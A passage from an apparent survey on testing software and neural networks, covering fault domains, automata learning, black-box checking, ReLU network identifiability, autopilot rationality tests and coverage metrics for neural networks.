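A small m is hard to justify for a black box. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional Boolean variable in the code can double the number of states. The earlier controller with a counter, which ignores obstacle reports after the ten-thousandth, has more than 10,000 states.

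### Faults that are only a few steps away

Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance. Their fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by one of the usual beginnings followed by at most e further inputs. Such a machine can have up to

n + (1 + k + … + k^(e − 1)) × (nk − n + 1)

states. The last factor counts the new states one step away, since the n known states have nk outgoing transitions and n − 1 of those lead to other known states. For the braking controller with e = 10, this comes to 4,095 states. The same 8,192 tests that covered all controllers with up to 13 states therefore also cover much larger ones, provided that no state is more than ten reports away from a known one. A model of the FreeBSD operating system's network software has 55 states and 13 inputs, and two extra steps allow up to 9,309 states.

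Vaandrager and Melse proved that passing the W-method's existing tests establishes much more than people had thought, but this is not true of every method. One of their examples is a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. SPYH, a method that needs less testing, produces five tests that catch every faulty turnstile with up to three states. A faulty five-state turnstile passes all five tests, although each of its states is at most one input away from a known one. The sequence "coin, push, coin, push" would have revealed the fault. The older guarantee did not show this difference between the methods.

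The test suites can still miss faults in machines with states many steps away from the others. Examples are the controller with the counter and a machine that misbehaves only after a long secret combination, an example that goes back to Edward Moore in 1956. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults lie within a few steps. They cite one encouraging experiment, in which Felix Hübner and colleagues planted faults in a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W-method and a closely related method found clearly more faults than random testing, even when the faulty system lay outside the fault domain.

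Assuming that most inputs are irrelevant at most times also reduces the number of tests. Kruger and colleagues describe a coffee machine with four inputs whose "tea" button never does anything. For one two-state model of the machine, allowing two extra states gives 112 tests. Leaving "tea" and "espresso" out of the middle part of each test reduces this to 12. But a tester facing a black box cannot know that a button is irrelevant, so Kruger and colleagues combine several reduced suites and favor those that have found errors before. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) stop each test at the first error message. This loses no information if every later answer is also an error.

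Larrauri and Bloem reduce the number of tests by using knowledge of the surrounding system. If a known component supplies all the inputs to the component under test, only the sequences that the known component can produce need testing. Their method handles combinations of up to a thousand states. In the car, the neural network supplies the controller's inputs. Nobody has a state machine for the network, so the controller has to be correct for every sequence of reports.

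### Learning the specification from the system

The same ideas can be used to construct a state machine from a system's outputs, rather than to compare the system with a known machine. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, does this with two kinds of query. An *output query* runs an input sequence on the system and records the outputs. An *equivalence query* presents a hypothesis, which is a complete state machine, to a teacher who either confirms it or returns an input sequence on which it is wrong.

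L* keeps a table of the answers after different input sequences. If two sequences lead to the same answers, the algorithm provisionally treats them as leading to the same state. Whenever it finds a new state, it tries every input from there, until no new states appear. For the corrected braking controller the result is:

| Sequence so far | Output on "obstacle" | Output on "clear" | Inferred state |
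|---|---|---|---|
| none | warn | cruise | cruise |
| clear | warn | cruise | cruise |
| obstacle | brake | brake | warn |
| obstacle, obstacle | brake | cruise | brake |
| obstacle, clear | brake | cruise | brake |
| obstacle, obstacle, obstacle | brake | cruise | brake |
| obstacle, obstacle, clear | warn | cruise | cruise |

These 14 answers come from eight complete runs, which use the same sequences as the W-method's suite for m = 3. The controller with the faulty fourth state gives identical answers, so L* would produce the correct controller as a model of the faulty one. A teacher would return the counterexample "clear, obstacle, obstacle", and L* would then add "obstacle, obstacle" as a new column. The outputs in that column would be "warn, brake" at the start but "warn, warn" after "clear", so L* would add the fourth state to its model.

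For a black box there is no such teacher. In practice, a conformance test replaces it, with the hypothesis as the specification, and the limit on the number of states applies again. Kruger and colleagues (2026) report that testing hypotheses takes up most of the interaction with a system, and that learning a complete model of a large real system is often not feasible within a day. Rahman and Eisty (2025) therefore seem rather optimistic when they present scalability as one of the main strengths of learning-based testing in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, their review of 52 papers on the subject.

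Their review traces the idea to work that predates L*. In 1982 Timothy Budd and Angluin proposed that a set of tests is adequate if the program inferred from it is equivalent to the program under test. Elaine Weyuker developed a similar view of testing as inference in 1983. Treating testing as inference gives testers a reason to choose one input over another, because the most informative tests are those that might contradict the current model.

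### Checking the model before it is finished

Finding faults may not require a complete model. In 1999 Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed *black-box checking*, which runs a model checker on every hypothesis, including the early ones. If the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, conformance tests look for differences between it and the system. If it violates the requirement, the model checker produces a counterexample, which the tester runs on the real system. Either the system misbehaves in the same way, which proves a fault, or it behaves differently, and the learner uses the difference to correct the hypothesis.

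The first draft of the braking controller is an easy case. Its warn and brake states respond identically to every report, so L* merges them and proposes a machine with two states after six runs. The model checker finds the same counterexample as before, "obstacle, clear". The real controller also fails to brake on this sequence, so the tester has found the fault without running any conformance tests.

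*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, December 2025) was the first published systematic test of this approach. The test used 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers, covering Bluetooth devices, secure-connection software and components of ASML's chip-making machines, each with requirements about what must never happen. Where the full model could be learned, black-box checking needed on average 3.4 per cent as many queries as learning the full model first and checking only that. It needed 27.2 per cent as many queries to build hypotheses but only 1.9 per cent as many to test them, so most of the saving came from the conformance tests.

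The approach also worked on systems too large to learn completely. In a set of 30 ASML models from a 2019 competition, it found 94 per cent of the violations. One of these models has 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to find all five of its violated requirements. A poor model is still useful because the tester checks every suspected violation on the real system.

Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with ordinary model-based testing, which generated tests from the requirements and tried new inputs at random. They allowed ordinary testing ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Black-box checking found all 27 violations in this comparison in every repetition. Ordinary testing found 19 of them at least once, but only seven every time. On average, black-box checking needed 260 queries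 to find a violation, and ordinary testing needed 1,498 tests.

These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. All 77 systems were simulations built from models that earlier learning projects had produced, so they were deterministic and suited to learning. In most experiments, the researchers also stopped testing as soon as the hypothesis was correct, which they could do only because they already knew the correct model. With a real black box, a tester would have to continue until the budget ran out. But stopping early affects the total effort of learning more than the number of queries before the first fault, and the comparison with ordinary testing does not depend on it.

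Protocols suit the method because they have a small set of messages. Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025) apply a similar process to contactless cards and car diagnostics in *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*. They learn a state machine, label its states with facts such as "authenticated", and check it against general security requirements. They then replay any counterexample on the live device. Someone who knows the protocol has to supply the labels, because the learned machine contains only messages and answers.

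### Extracting automata from trained networks

A *recurrent* neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores a list of numbers between steps, much as a state machine stores its state. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used such a network as the teacher for L*. They answered output queries by running the network and checking whether it accepted the sequence. For equivalence queries, they grouped the network's possible lists of numbers into a finite number of regions, which gave a second, approximate automaton, and compared this with the automaton that L* proposed. When the two automata disagreed on a sequence, the researchers ran the network on it to find out which was wrong. They gave the sequence to L* as a counterexample if its automaton was wrong, and divided the regions more finely if the other one was.

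The two automata agreeing is weaker evidence than passing a conformance test with a justified fault domain, because both automata approximate the network and two lists of numbers in the same region may lead to different behavior later. A disagreement always yields an input sequence that anyone can run on the network.

*Transformers*, the networks behind current language models, do not carry a state forward as recurrent networks do. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the approach of Weiss and colleagues to them. According to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), that method first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from the imitation. The second paper objects that the automaton then describes the imitation rather than the transformer. This is a good objection, because a tester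 would want to find any input on which the two networks differ.

The second paper instead extracts automata from the transformer directly. It argues that a transformer that recognises a *regular language* (a set of sequences that some finite automaton can recognise) must in effect simulate states. That condition is reasonable for a network trained on such a language, but the argument gives no assurance about a model trained to write ordinary text, for which there may be no small automaton to find.

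For robots, *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses an extended version of L* to build a machine with probabilistic transitions. It answers queries from a dataset of recorded movements, so it cannot answer a query about a sequence that nobody recorded. L* therefore loses one of its main advantages, the ability to try unusual inputs that would separate two states.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also works from recordings, in this case of language models carrying out multi-step tasks. Its automata store which step has directly followed which, and can help predict failures. But if one recording is "ask, wait, delete" and another is "skip, wait, stop", an automaton that stores only the last step would also allow "skip, wait, delete", which may never have happened. It would also leave out anything the agent can do but has not yet done. A model checker could therefore raise a false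 alarm or miss a real danger.

All these methods need a finite set of symbols, which someone has to define. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning the strategies of AI agents, uses a language model to guide this step. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees. For a program that detects network attacks, its method divided the number of data flows into three ranges, with boundaries at 454 and 3,500. Across this program and an autopilot, the resulting machines had 49 per cent fewer states and transitions than machines based on experts' ranges, and were 42 per cent more accurate.

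The obvious symbols for a pedestrian detector would be "picture with a pedestrian" and "picture without one". To ask a query, the tester would have to replace each symbol with an actual picture. The network may recognise one pedestrian and miss the next, so the same symbol would produce different answers. L* would wrongly infer a hidden state from this, when the actual cause is that the two pictures needed separate symbols.

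### Why a limit on the states does not help

The pedestrian network stores nothing between pictures, so it has only one state. Knowing this limit on the number of states doesn't make complete testing practical. With m = n = 1, the W-method requires k tests, where k is the number of possible inputs. The tester would have to try every possible picture, which is infeasible even for small pictures.

A network with memory has the opposite problem. Suppose a small recurrent network replaces the braking controller and stores ten 32-bit numbers between reports. It still receives only "obstacle" or "clear", but its memory can take 2^320 different values, or about 2 × 10^96. This is a valid upper limit on its number of states, but any test suite based on it would be too large to run. The network may behave like a machine with only three states, but that is hard to establish from its parameters.

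A language model has both problems. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word parts), there are about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens, and each could in principle lead to different behaviour later. The newer fault domains do not help much, because every extra step in the middle of a test multiplies the number of tests by 50,000, so two extra steps multiply it by 2.5 billion.

The small recurrent network is nevertheless a good candidate for black-box checking. It has two inputs and three outputs, the requirement fits on one line, and a tester can restart it and run millions of sequences. If the model checker finds a counterexample and the network reproduces it, the fault is real, however many states the network has. Only the conclusion from a pass depends on the fault domain. After the 8,192 tests with e = 10, the tester can conclude that the network behaves like the specified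 controller if all its states lie within ten reports of the three known ones, but the tests cannot confirm that they do.

Kruger and colleagues (2024) list neural-network policies among the systems from which researchers have learned automata. A tester does not need L* for a memoryless policy that chooses actions in a world with 5,000 positions, because 5,000 queries, one per position, determine its behaviour completely. In each of these cases the method works because the interface is small, whether the component behind it was learned or programmed.

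### Networks of a known architecture as a fault domain

The tester of a learned component may not know its number of states but usually knows its *architecture*, meaning the number and arrangement of its artificial neurons. The fault domain could then be all networks with that architecture. A finite test suite would be complete if any two of these networks that agreed on every test also agreed on every other input.

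For a very common type of network this is impossible with any one suite. Its neurons use the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that for every finite set of test inputs between 0 and 1, there are two different ReLU networks with only three hidden neurons each that agree on all of them. The proof fits a narrow spike between two test inputs. Suppose someone tests a network at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Writing R for ReLU, consider

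f(x) = (R(x − 0.5002) − 2R(x − 0.5005) + R(x − 0.5008)) / 0.0003

This function is zero at all 1,001 test inputs but equals 1 at 0.5005. The tests cannot distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero.

The same paper shows that finitely many inputs can identify networks that use certain smooth functions instead of ReLU. These functions are *analytic*, so they cannot be exactly zero over an interval and nonzero elsewhere, which rules out a perfect spike. The result requires exact outputs, because a smooth network with large enough parameters can form an almost perfect spike whose value at every test input is smaller than rounding error.

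For ReLU networks, the paper gives an approximate result. If test inputs are drawn at random from some distribution, a network that agrees with the target on all of them is probably close to it on average. The number of inputs must grow with L × q × ln q, where q is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. For a million parameters and ten layers, that is about 138 million inputs times a constant. Observing the hidden neurons as well removes the factor L.

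A network can be close to correct on average and still make the errors that matter most in a braking system. The theorem measures distance as the square root of the average squared difference. By that measure, the spike above is only 0.014 away from zero if all inputs are equally likely, even though it differs from zero by 1 at its peak. A network that misses a rare kind of pedestrian would look just as close to a correct one.

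The impossibility proof concerns a single suite that has to work for all networks, but a conformance tester knows the specification in advance and can design the tests for it. Suppose the specification is itself a ReLU network with one input and three hidden neurons, and its graph has four straight pieces joined by three bends. Twelve test inputs, three inside each piece, identify it among all networks of the same architecture. Any such network has at most three bends and needs one between each pair of neighbouring pieces to pass, which leaves none for a spike.

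Larger networks are much harder. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a deep network's outputs determine its parameters, apart from changes that leave the function the same, such as swapping two neurons. But this result requires the outputs on a whole region of inputs, and the paper says a comparable result for finitely many inputs would be "a major step forward". *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) still found only limited research on finite samples. It mentions a technique by David Rolnick and Konrad Kording that reconstructs a ReLU network from queries, but does not state how many queries an exact result needs.

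Even a perfect answer would not solve the pedestrian detector problem. The W-method compares a system with a correct specification, which here would have to be a network that recognises every pedestrian correctly. If the developers had such a network, they would install it. They also already know their own network's parameters, so they would learn nothing new by identifying it from its outputs.

This fault domain does suit the narrower task of checking whether a chip in the car is running the network that the manufacturer approved. The approved network is then the specification, and a corrupted parameter leaves the architecture unchanged. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a finite set of inputs distinguishes a network from all others with nearly the same parameters. In principle, a set that meets the condition would reveal any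 sufficiently small parameter change that affects the network's behaviour, provided the tester can measure the outputs precisely enough. It might miss a fault in the software that prepares the camera pictures, because that lies outside the fault domain.

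## When one test can stand for many

A complete test suite for the pedestrian network would need a test for every possible picture. Testers of ordinary programs rarely try every input either. They divide the inputs into classes, test one member of each class and assume that the other members behave in the same way. Gaudel and her colleagues named this assumption the *uniformity hypothesis*. For a class C of inputs, it reads:

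if the system passes for some x in C, then it passes for every x in C

Suppose the braking controller should sound a louder alarm at speeds above 50 km/h. The specification suggests two classes, up to 50 and above 50, so a tester might try 30 and 80. If the programmer wrote "50 or more" instead of "more than 50", both tests pass even though the program is wrong at exactly 50. Testers know this kind of mistake well, so they also test values at the edge of each class.

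Reading the code helps a tester choose classes but does not guarantee that they are uniform. For example, a program that doubles a number when it should square it gives the right answer for 2. It runs the same line of code for every other number and gets nearly all of them wrong.

### Coverage, worst cases and adversarial examples

Coverage criteria rely on the same inference, with classes drawn from the program's structure. *Branch coverage*, for example, requires the tests to take every branch of the program. A tester who stops there assumes that inputs taking the same branch tend to succeed or fail together. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) require that two test sets with the same coverage give the system roughly the same score. The doubling program violates this requirement. The test sets {2} and {3} both cover all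 of its code, but it passes one and fails the other.

In worst-case testing, engineers order the inputs by difficulty, test the hardest one, and infer from a pass that the system would also pass on the rest. For example, an engineer who has tested a lift with its maximum load does not repeat the test for every lighter load, because the physics of cables implies that a cable that holds a tonne also holds half a tonne.

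For neural networks, adversarial examples are counterexamples to the uniformity hypothesis. Any class defined by what a picture shows, such as "adult crossing from the left in daylight", contains both the original picture and the slightly changed one that the network gets wrong, so passing on the first doesn't guarantee passing on the second. Much smaller classes would avoid the problem, and some tools can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a tiny region around one picture. But each region needs its own proof, and there are far too many regions to check them all.

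### The hardest case that is still safe

Driving situations have a natural order of difficulty. Suppose a car is joining a main road from a side road. It has to give way to a car arriving on the main road, and a third car is stopped in its path just beyond the junction. The merging car can wait or accelerate and go first. Going first gets harder as the arriving car gets closer and as the space between the junction and the stopped car shrinks. One would expect an autopilot that manages a small gap to manage a larger one too.

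The 2024 paper assumed that any well-designed autopilot satisfies this, and concentrated its tests on the hardest cases. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked the assumption in simulation on eight openly available autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL are modular, with separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are "end-to-end" systems, which use learned networks for most of the steps from sensor data to driving commands.

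A hard test is fair only if the car can pass it, and many test generators don't account for this. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents from a tool called AV-Fuzzer to other vehicles. In another study, other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. Such tests are unsound because a correct autopilot would fail them too.

To find the hardest safe case, Li and colleagues first fix the behaviour of the other cars at its worst. The arriving car drives at the speed limit, vl, and the car ahead does not move. Any manoeuvre that is safe under these conditions is also safe if the arriving car is slower or further away, or if the car ahead has left more room. The calculation then needs three functions that describe what the car under test can do, which engineers can measure in the simulator:

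- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
- TA(x, v) is the time it needs to cover distance x when it accelerates from speed v.
- VA(x, v) is the speed it has then reached.

If the car starts at distance x_e from the point where the routes meet, with speed v_e, the smallest safe distances for the arriving car and the standing car are

x̂_a = vl × TA(x_e, v_e)

x̂_f = B(VA(x_e, v_e))

The first formula gives the distance the arriving car covers before the car under test reaches the meeting point. The second gives the distance the car under test needs to stop after that point.

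Suppose a car is 12 metres before the meeting point, moving at 4 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s². If it accelerates, it reaches the point after 2 seconds at 8 m/s and then needs 8 metres to stop. An arriving car at the speed limit of 15 m/s covers 30 metres in those 2 seconds. The hardest safe case therefore has the arriving car 30 metres from the meeting point and the standing car 8 metres beyond it. If either distance is smaller, the first car should wait, and it has room to do so because it can stop within 2 metres.

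Tests can also be too easy. If the car kept its speed, it would reach the meeting point after 3 seconds, and the arriving car would cover 45 metres in that time. When the arriving car starts more than 45 metres away, even an autopilot that ignores it passes. Useful tests therefore place the arriving car between 30 and 45 metres away.

### Autopilots that fail easier cases

Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if passing a harder case implies passing the easier ones. In the example, a rational autopilot that passes with distances x_a and x_f must also pass whenever both distances are at least as large.

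They tested four kinds of situation: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing intersections with yield signs, and crossing intersections with traffic lights. In each, they varied the two distances around the calculated limits. The table gives each type of failure as a percentage of the test cases for a situation. A range shows the lowest and highest percentages among the situations in which that failure occurred.

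| Autopilot | Type | Failures at the switch from waiting to going first | Failures in easier cases after passing harder ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | modular | 0.8 to 55.4 | 3.9 (lane change) |
| Autoware | modular | 16.7 to 61.2 | none |
| Carla | modular | 9.0 to 47.5 | none |
| LGSVL | modular | 10.5 to 58.1 | none |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | 5.1 to 65.5 | 1.7 (merge), 3.8 (lane change) |
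| MILE | end-to-end | 9.5 to 60.3 | 7.3 (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser | end-to-end | 6.8 to 71.5 | 4.2 (merge) |
| LMDrive | end-to-end | 2.5 | 4.9 (merge) |

All four end-to-end autopilots failed some easier cases after passing harder ones, at rates of 1.7 to 7.3 per cent in the affected situations. Apollo was the only modular autopilot that did this.

The contrast is probably stronger than these counts suggest. An autopilot can only show this kind of failure if it has passed a harder case, and some autopilots never passed one. For example, Transfuser never changed lanes at any distance. Each group has 16 combinations of autopilot and situation. Excluding those in which the autopilot failed from every starting state and at every distance leaves 10 in the end-to-end group and 14 in the modular group. Irrational safety failures occurred in five of the 10 end-to-end combinations and one of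 the 14 modular combinations.

Most failures occurred at the switch from waiting to going first, where the autopilots overestimated their ability to get across before the arriving car. Li and colleagues count these failures separately, but by definition they lie between the small gaps at which an autopilot waits and the large gaps at which it goes. If waiting safely counts as a pass, the autopilot has passed a harder case, with a smaller gap, and failed an easier one, so none of the eight is rational. Apollo also made the opposite mistake, waiting in 12.7 per cent of the merging tests when it could have gone safely.

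The tests include only two other cars because of a further assumption. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) states, as a principle of responsibility, that a vehicle has to drive safely with respect to the first vehicle ahead and the first one arriving from the side. Under this principle, all situations with the same first two vehicles form one class, however many others are behind them. LMDrive, however, behaved differently in two situations from the same class. It merged in front of an arriving car that was 35 metres from the merge point, but when there was a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, it waited for both. Autopilots can even pass a test and then fail it when the whole situation is rotated on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged.

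### Starting in the middle of a manoeuvre

Coverage of states needs another assumption. If a test drives the car through a hundred states, a tester can count them all as tested if the autopilot would behave the same way when started from any of them. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*, meaning that if the autopilot passes when started from one state, it also passes when started from any later state on the same path.

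For braking, determinacy has a simple formula. Let VB(v, x) be the speed that remains after braking from speed v over distance x. Then for any two distances x and d,

VB(v, x + d) = VB(VB(v, x), d)

The car must slow down in the same way whether it brakes in one go or starts afresh partway through. Constant deceleration meets this requirement. At 5 m/s², a car needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It slows to 27.5 m/s in the first 14.4 metres and stops after another 75.6, the same distance it would need if it started braking at 27.5 m/s.

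All of the eight autopilots except LGSVL's violated the formula. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 metres. A car at 27.5 m/s covers 26 metres in just under a second, so a delay before the brakes take full effect could explain the result, though there may be other causes.

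None of the eight was determinate when accelerating. In one test, the Carla autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, 11.05 metres before the meeting point, with the arriving car 27.6 metres away, and crossed safely. After 2.7 metres it was driving at 6.3 m/s and the arriving car was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that situation, the autopilot accelerated less and the cars collided.

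The autopilot's state, in the state-machine sense, includes more than position and speed. Two runs can match on both and still differ in something the autopilot stores internally, such as its current plan. A tester who counts a state as covered once the car has reached that position and speed is therefore merging states that behave differently. The modular autopilots had this problem too, so learning cannot be the only cause.

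Engineers can make simple manoeuvres determinate by computing each step only from the present state. With 100 values each for the starting distance x_e, the starting speed v_e, and the distances x_a and x_f, there are 100 million test cases. If the autopilot is rational, only the hardest pair of x_a and x_f needs testing for each start, which leaves 10,000 cases. If it is also determinate, only the largest starting distance needs testing at each speed, which leaves 100.

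A few speeds can then stand for the rest if a faster start never makes the car arrive later or more slowly. In the earlier example, starting at 1 m/s takes 3 seconds and requires the arriving car to be 45 metres away, while starting at 4 m/s requires 8 metres of room in front of the standing car. A gap of 45 metres and 8 metres of room are therefore enough for every speed in between. These requirements exclude some safe cases, such as a start at 3 m/s with the arriving car 40 metres away, but smaller speed intervals exclude fewer. Unlike the classes at the start of this section, this interval comes with an argument for why its members behave alike.

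These open research systems were tested in simulation, and the percentages depend on which distances the researchers tried, so they don't estimate how often any commercial car would fail. But one failure in an easier case is enough to refute the general inference. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the outset, and they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system.

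### Classes taken from a trained classifier

The order of difficulty for driving comes from physics, but pictures have no such order. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose taking the classes from the trained network itself. They consider a camera system that detects obstacles for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. Its network turns each picture into a number, where 1 means "obstacle" and anything lower means "no obstacle".

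Two pictures belong to the same class if the first can be gradually changed into the second while the output stays at 1. Gleirscher and colleagues find these classes with a method by Alessandro Benfenati and Alessio Marta. The method approximates each layer of the network by a smooth function and measures the length of a path between two pictures by how much the output changes along it. Paths of length zero connect the members of a class.

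The network gives every member of such a class the same answer, but the uniformity hypothesis requires the answers to be equally *correct*. The path between two pictures of fallen trees might pass through a picture of an empty track, where the network would still report an obstacle. On a railway that would only cause a false alarm. The dangerous pictures show obstacles that the network misses, and they all lie outside the classes, which contain only pictures that the network classifies as obstacles.

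To search for these missing kinds of obstacle, Gleirscher and colleagues use the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to own every card in a series. A tester draws random pictures of real obstacles from a large database and notes the class of each. If class i appears with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws until every class has appeared is

E = ∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx

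For ten equally likely classes, E is about 29. The tester then supposes there is one more kind of obstacle, which the network misses and which appears with probability p_u. The tester runs repeated rounds of drawing to find how many draws would reveal it with high probability. If that many draws contain no missed obstacle, the tester concludes that the known classes are complete.

The test rules out only missing classes at least as common as p_u, so "complete" is too strong a word. The number of draws depends almost entirely on p_u. If the missing class makes up one picture in a thousand, the expected number rises from 29 to about 1,000, and a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one such picture requires about 3,000. To find a rare kind of missed obstacle, the method seems to need as many pictures as ordinary random sampling, although Gleirscher and colleagues present it as an alternative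 because random sampling needs too many when errors are very rare. The classes are more useful for showing which known kinds the test pictures have not yet covered.

The paper proposes the method but does not apply it to a trained network, so it is unclear how many classes a real network would have. If all the pictures that a network labels "obstacle" were connected, they would form a single class, and one picture would cover it. Gleirscher and colleagues also advise checking first that the network has no adversarial examples, such as two similar vehicles on a level crossing when the network recognises only one of them. A tester who could show this would already have shown much of what the uniformity hypothesis assumes.

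The train's second detector uses conventional image processing instead of a network. Its classes are much simpler to define. Two pictures belong to the same class if the program follows the same path through its code for both.

### Coverage inside a network

A neural network puts every picture through the same arithmetic, so the code path does not distinguish one input from another. Testing a single picture therefore gives practically complete code coverage.

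Researchers therefore tried to cover neurons instead of lines. In the original version of *neuron coverage*, a test suite covers a neuron if at least one test input pushes the neuron's output above a fixed threshold. Later versions are finer. One divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into, say, 1,000 sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts only outputs above the top of that range, on the theory that unusual values may cause unusual behaviour.

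The most elaborate version adapts *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, which aviation standards require for the most critical software. Under MC/DC, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is moving", three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. For networks, a neuron's sign takes the place of a condition. The tester looks for a pair of inputs where one neuron changes sign from one input to the other, and that change alone causes a neuron in the next layer to change sign.

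The sign of a single neuron often has no meaning that a person could name, unlike a condition such as "the car is moving", which someone wrote down for a reason. There are also many pairs to cover, with a million between two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found this criterion too slow for large networks and left it out of their main experiments.

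Chen and colleagues examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more errors. Adding pictures of any kind can raise coverage, so earlier experiments, in which coverage rose when researchers added adversarial pictures to a test set, were weaker evidence for this than they seemed. In the study, 5,000 ordinary pictures covered 58.53 per cent of the neuron sections in an image classifier. Adding another 5,000 ordinary pictures raised coverage to 64.50 per cent, while adding 5,000 adversarial ones instead raised it only to 63.83 per cent.

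They then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of network and dataset that covered pictures, driving and speech. For each setting they made 500 test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, each a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. For the five versions of neuron coverage in the study, test sets with higher coverage generally did not contain a clearly larger share of adversarial inputs or of inputs that the network got wrong.

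A different measure, *surprise coverage*, did better. It compares the network's internal values for each test input with those for the training data, and counts how many different degrees of unusualness the tests include. One of its two versions had at least a moderate correlation with the share of errors on more than half of the nine combinations. This makes sense, since a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data. But the measure still does not define classes of inputs in which one passing test can stand for the rest. The results also varied between networks, and testers have to choose several settings without much guidance.

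### Planting faults on purpose

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects planted faults. The tester makes many copies of the system, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on all of them. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite tells apart from the original.

The corrected braking controller has six table entries, and each could be changed to lead to either of two wrong modes, so there are 12 mutants. The single test "obstacle, obstacle" uses two of the entries and detects the four mutants that change them, for a score of 0.33. The W-method's eight tests detect all 12. A perfect score would not reveal the counter that makes the controller ignore obstacles after ten thousand reports, because none of the mutants contains a counter. The score indicates how well the tests detect real faults only if those faults resemble the planted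 ones.

To plant a fault in a neural network, a tester can change the parameters after training, or alter the training data or training program and train again. After retraining, a few changed answers do not prove that a test suite has detected the fault, because training involves random choices and even two networks from the same correct program usually differ slightly. When the tester changes parameters directly, it is hard to know which changes resemble real training mistakes.

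*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines these measures in one program. It calculates neuron coverage, surprise measures and mutation scores, plus two measures of how well the tests cover combinations of input features and the boundaries between the network's answers. Previously, each measure had its own software, some of it broken or unavailable, and the paper cites interviews in which industrial testers complained about this. ADEPT makes the measures easier to compare, but the paper does not report whether any of them predicts real failures.

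### Predicting combinations of disturbances

Another way to choose tests is to combine a few named conditions. Suppose a tester can vary the contrast, scale and blur of a picture, each in six steps from none to severe, which gives 216 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* with pairs requires only that each pair of settings for two different conditions appears in at least one test, which takes 36 tests. It assumes that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most failures. The tests may miss a failure that occurs only at one particular combination of all three settings.

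*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses test results from simple combinations of disturbances to predict the results for more complicated ones. The tool measures how often the network still classifies a set of labelled inputs correctly under each of the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances, then predicts that rate for the 125 combinations with three. Disturbances can interact, so a lane detector may work in fog and with motion blur but fail when both occur. Multiplying the separate success rates, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to get 0.504, would be enough only if the disturbances acted independently. The tool therefore trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on the results of the simpler tests.

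Arif and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, everyday objects, street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They then ran all 216 combinations for each task to check the predictions. More than 90 per cent of the estimates were within 0.1 of the true success rate. This somewhat overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because the 216 include 91 combinations that the tool had already measured. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 predicted combinations, up to about 17 per cent of those would be off by more than 0.1. The tool had measured no combinations in which all three disturbances are severe, and the largest error in the average success rate for that region was 0.109. The method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the network.

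With four disturbances there are 1,296 combinations, of which 171 have at most two disturbances. Training on these 171 gave errors comparable to those with three disturbances. Choosing the simplest combinations also worked better than choosing the same number at random.

This method estimates a success rate for each class instead of assuming the uniformity hypothesis. A rate of 0.97 for light fog with medium blur means that three pictures in a hundred failed, but the tester cannot tell from it which new pictures will fail. The estimate also holds only for the labelled pictures and the disturbances on the tester's list.

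## Systems that change or behave differently under test

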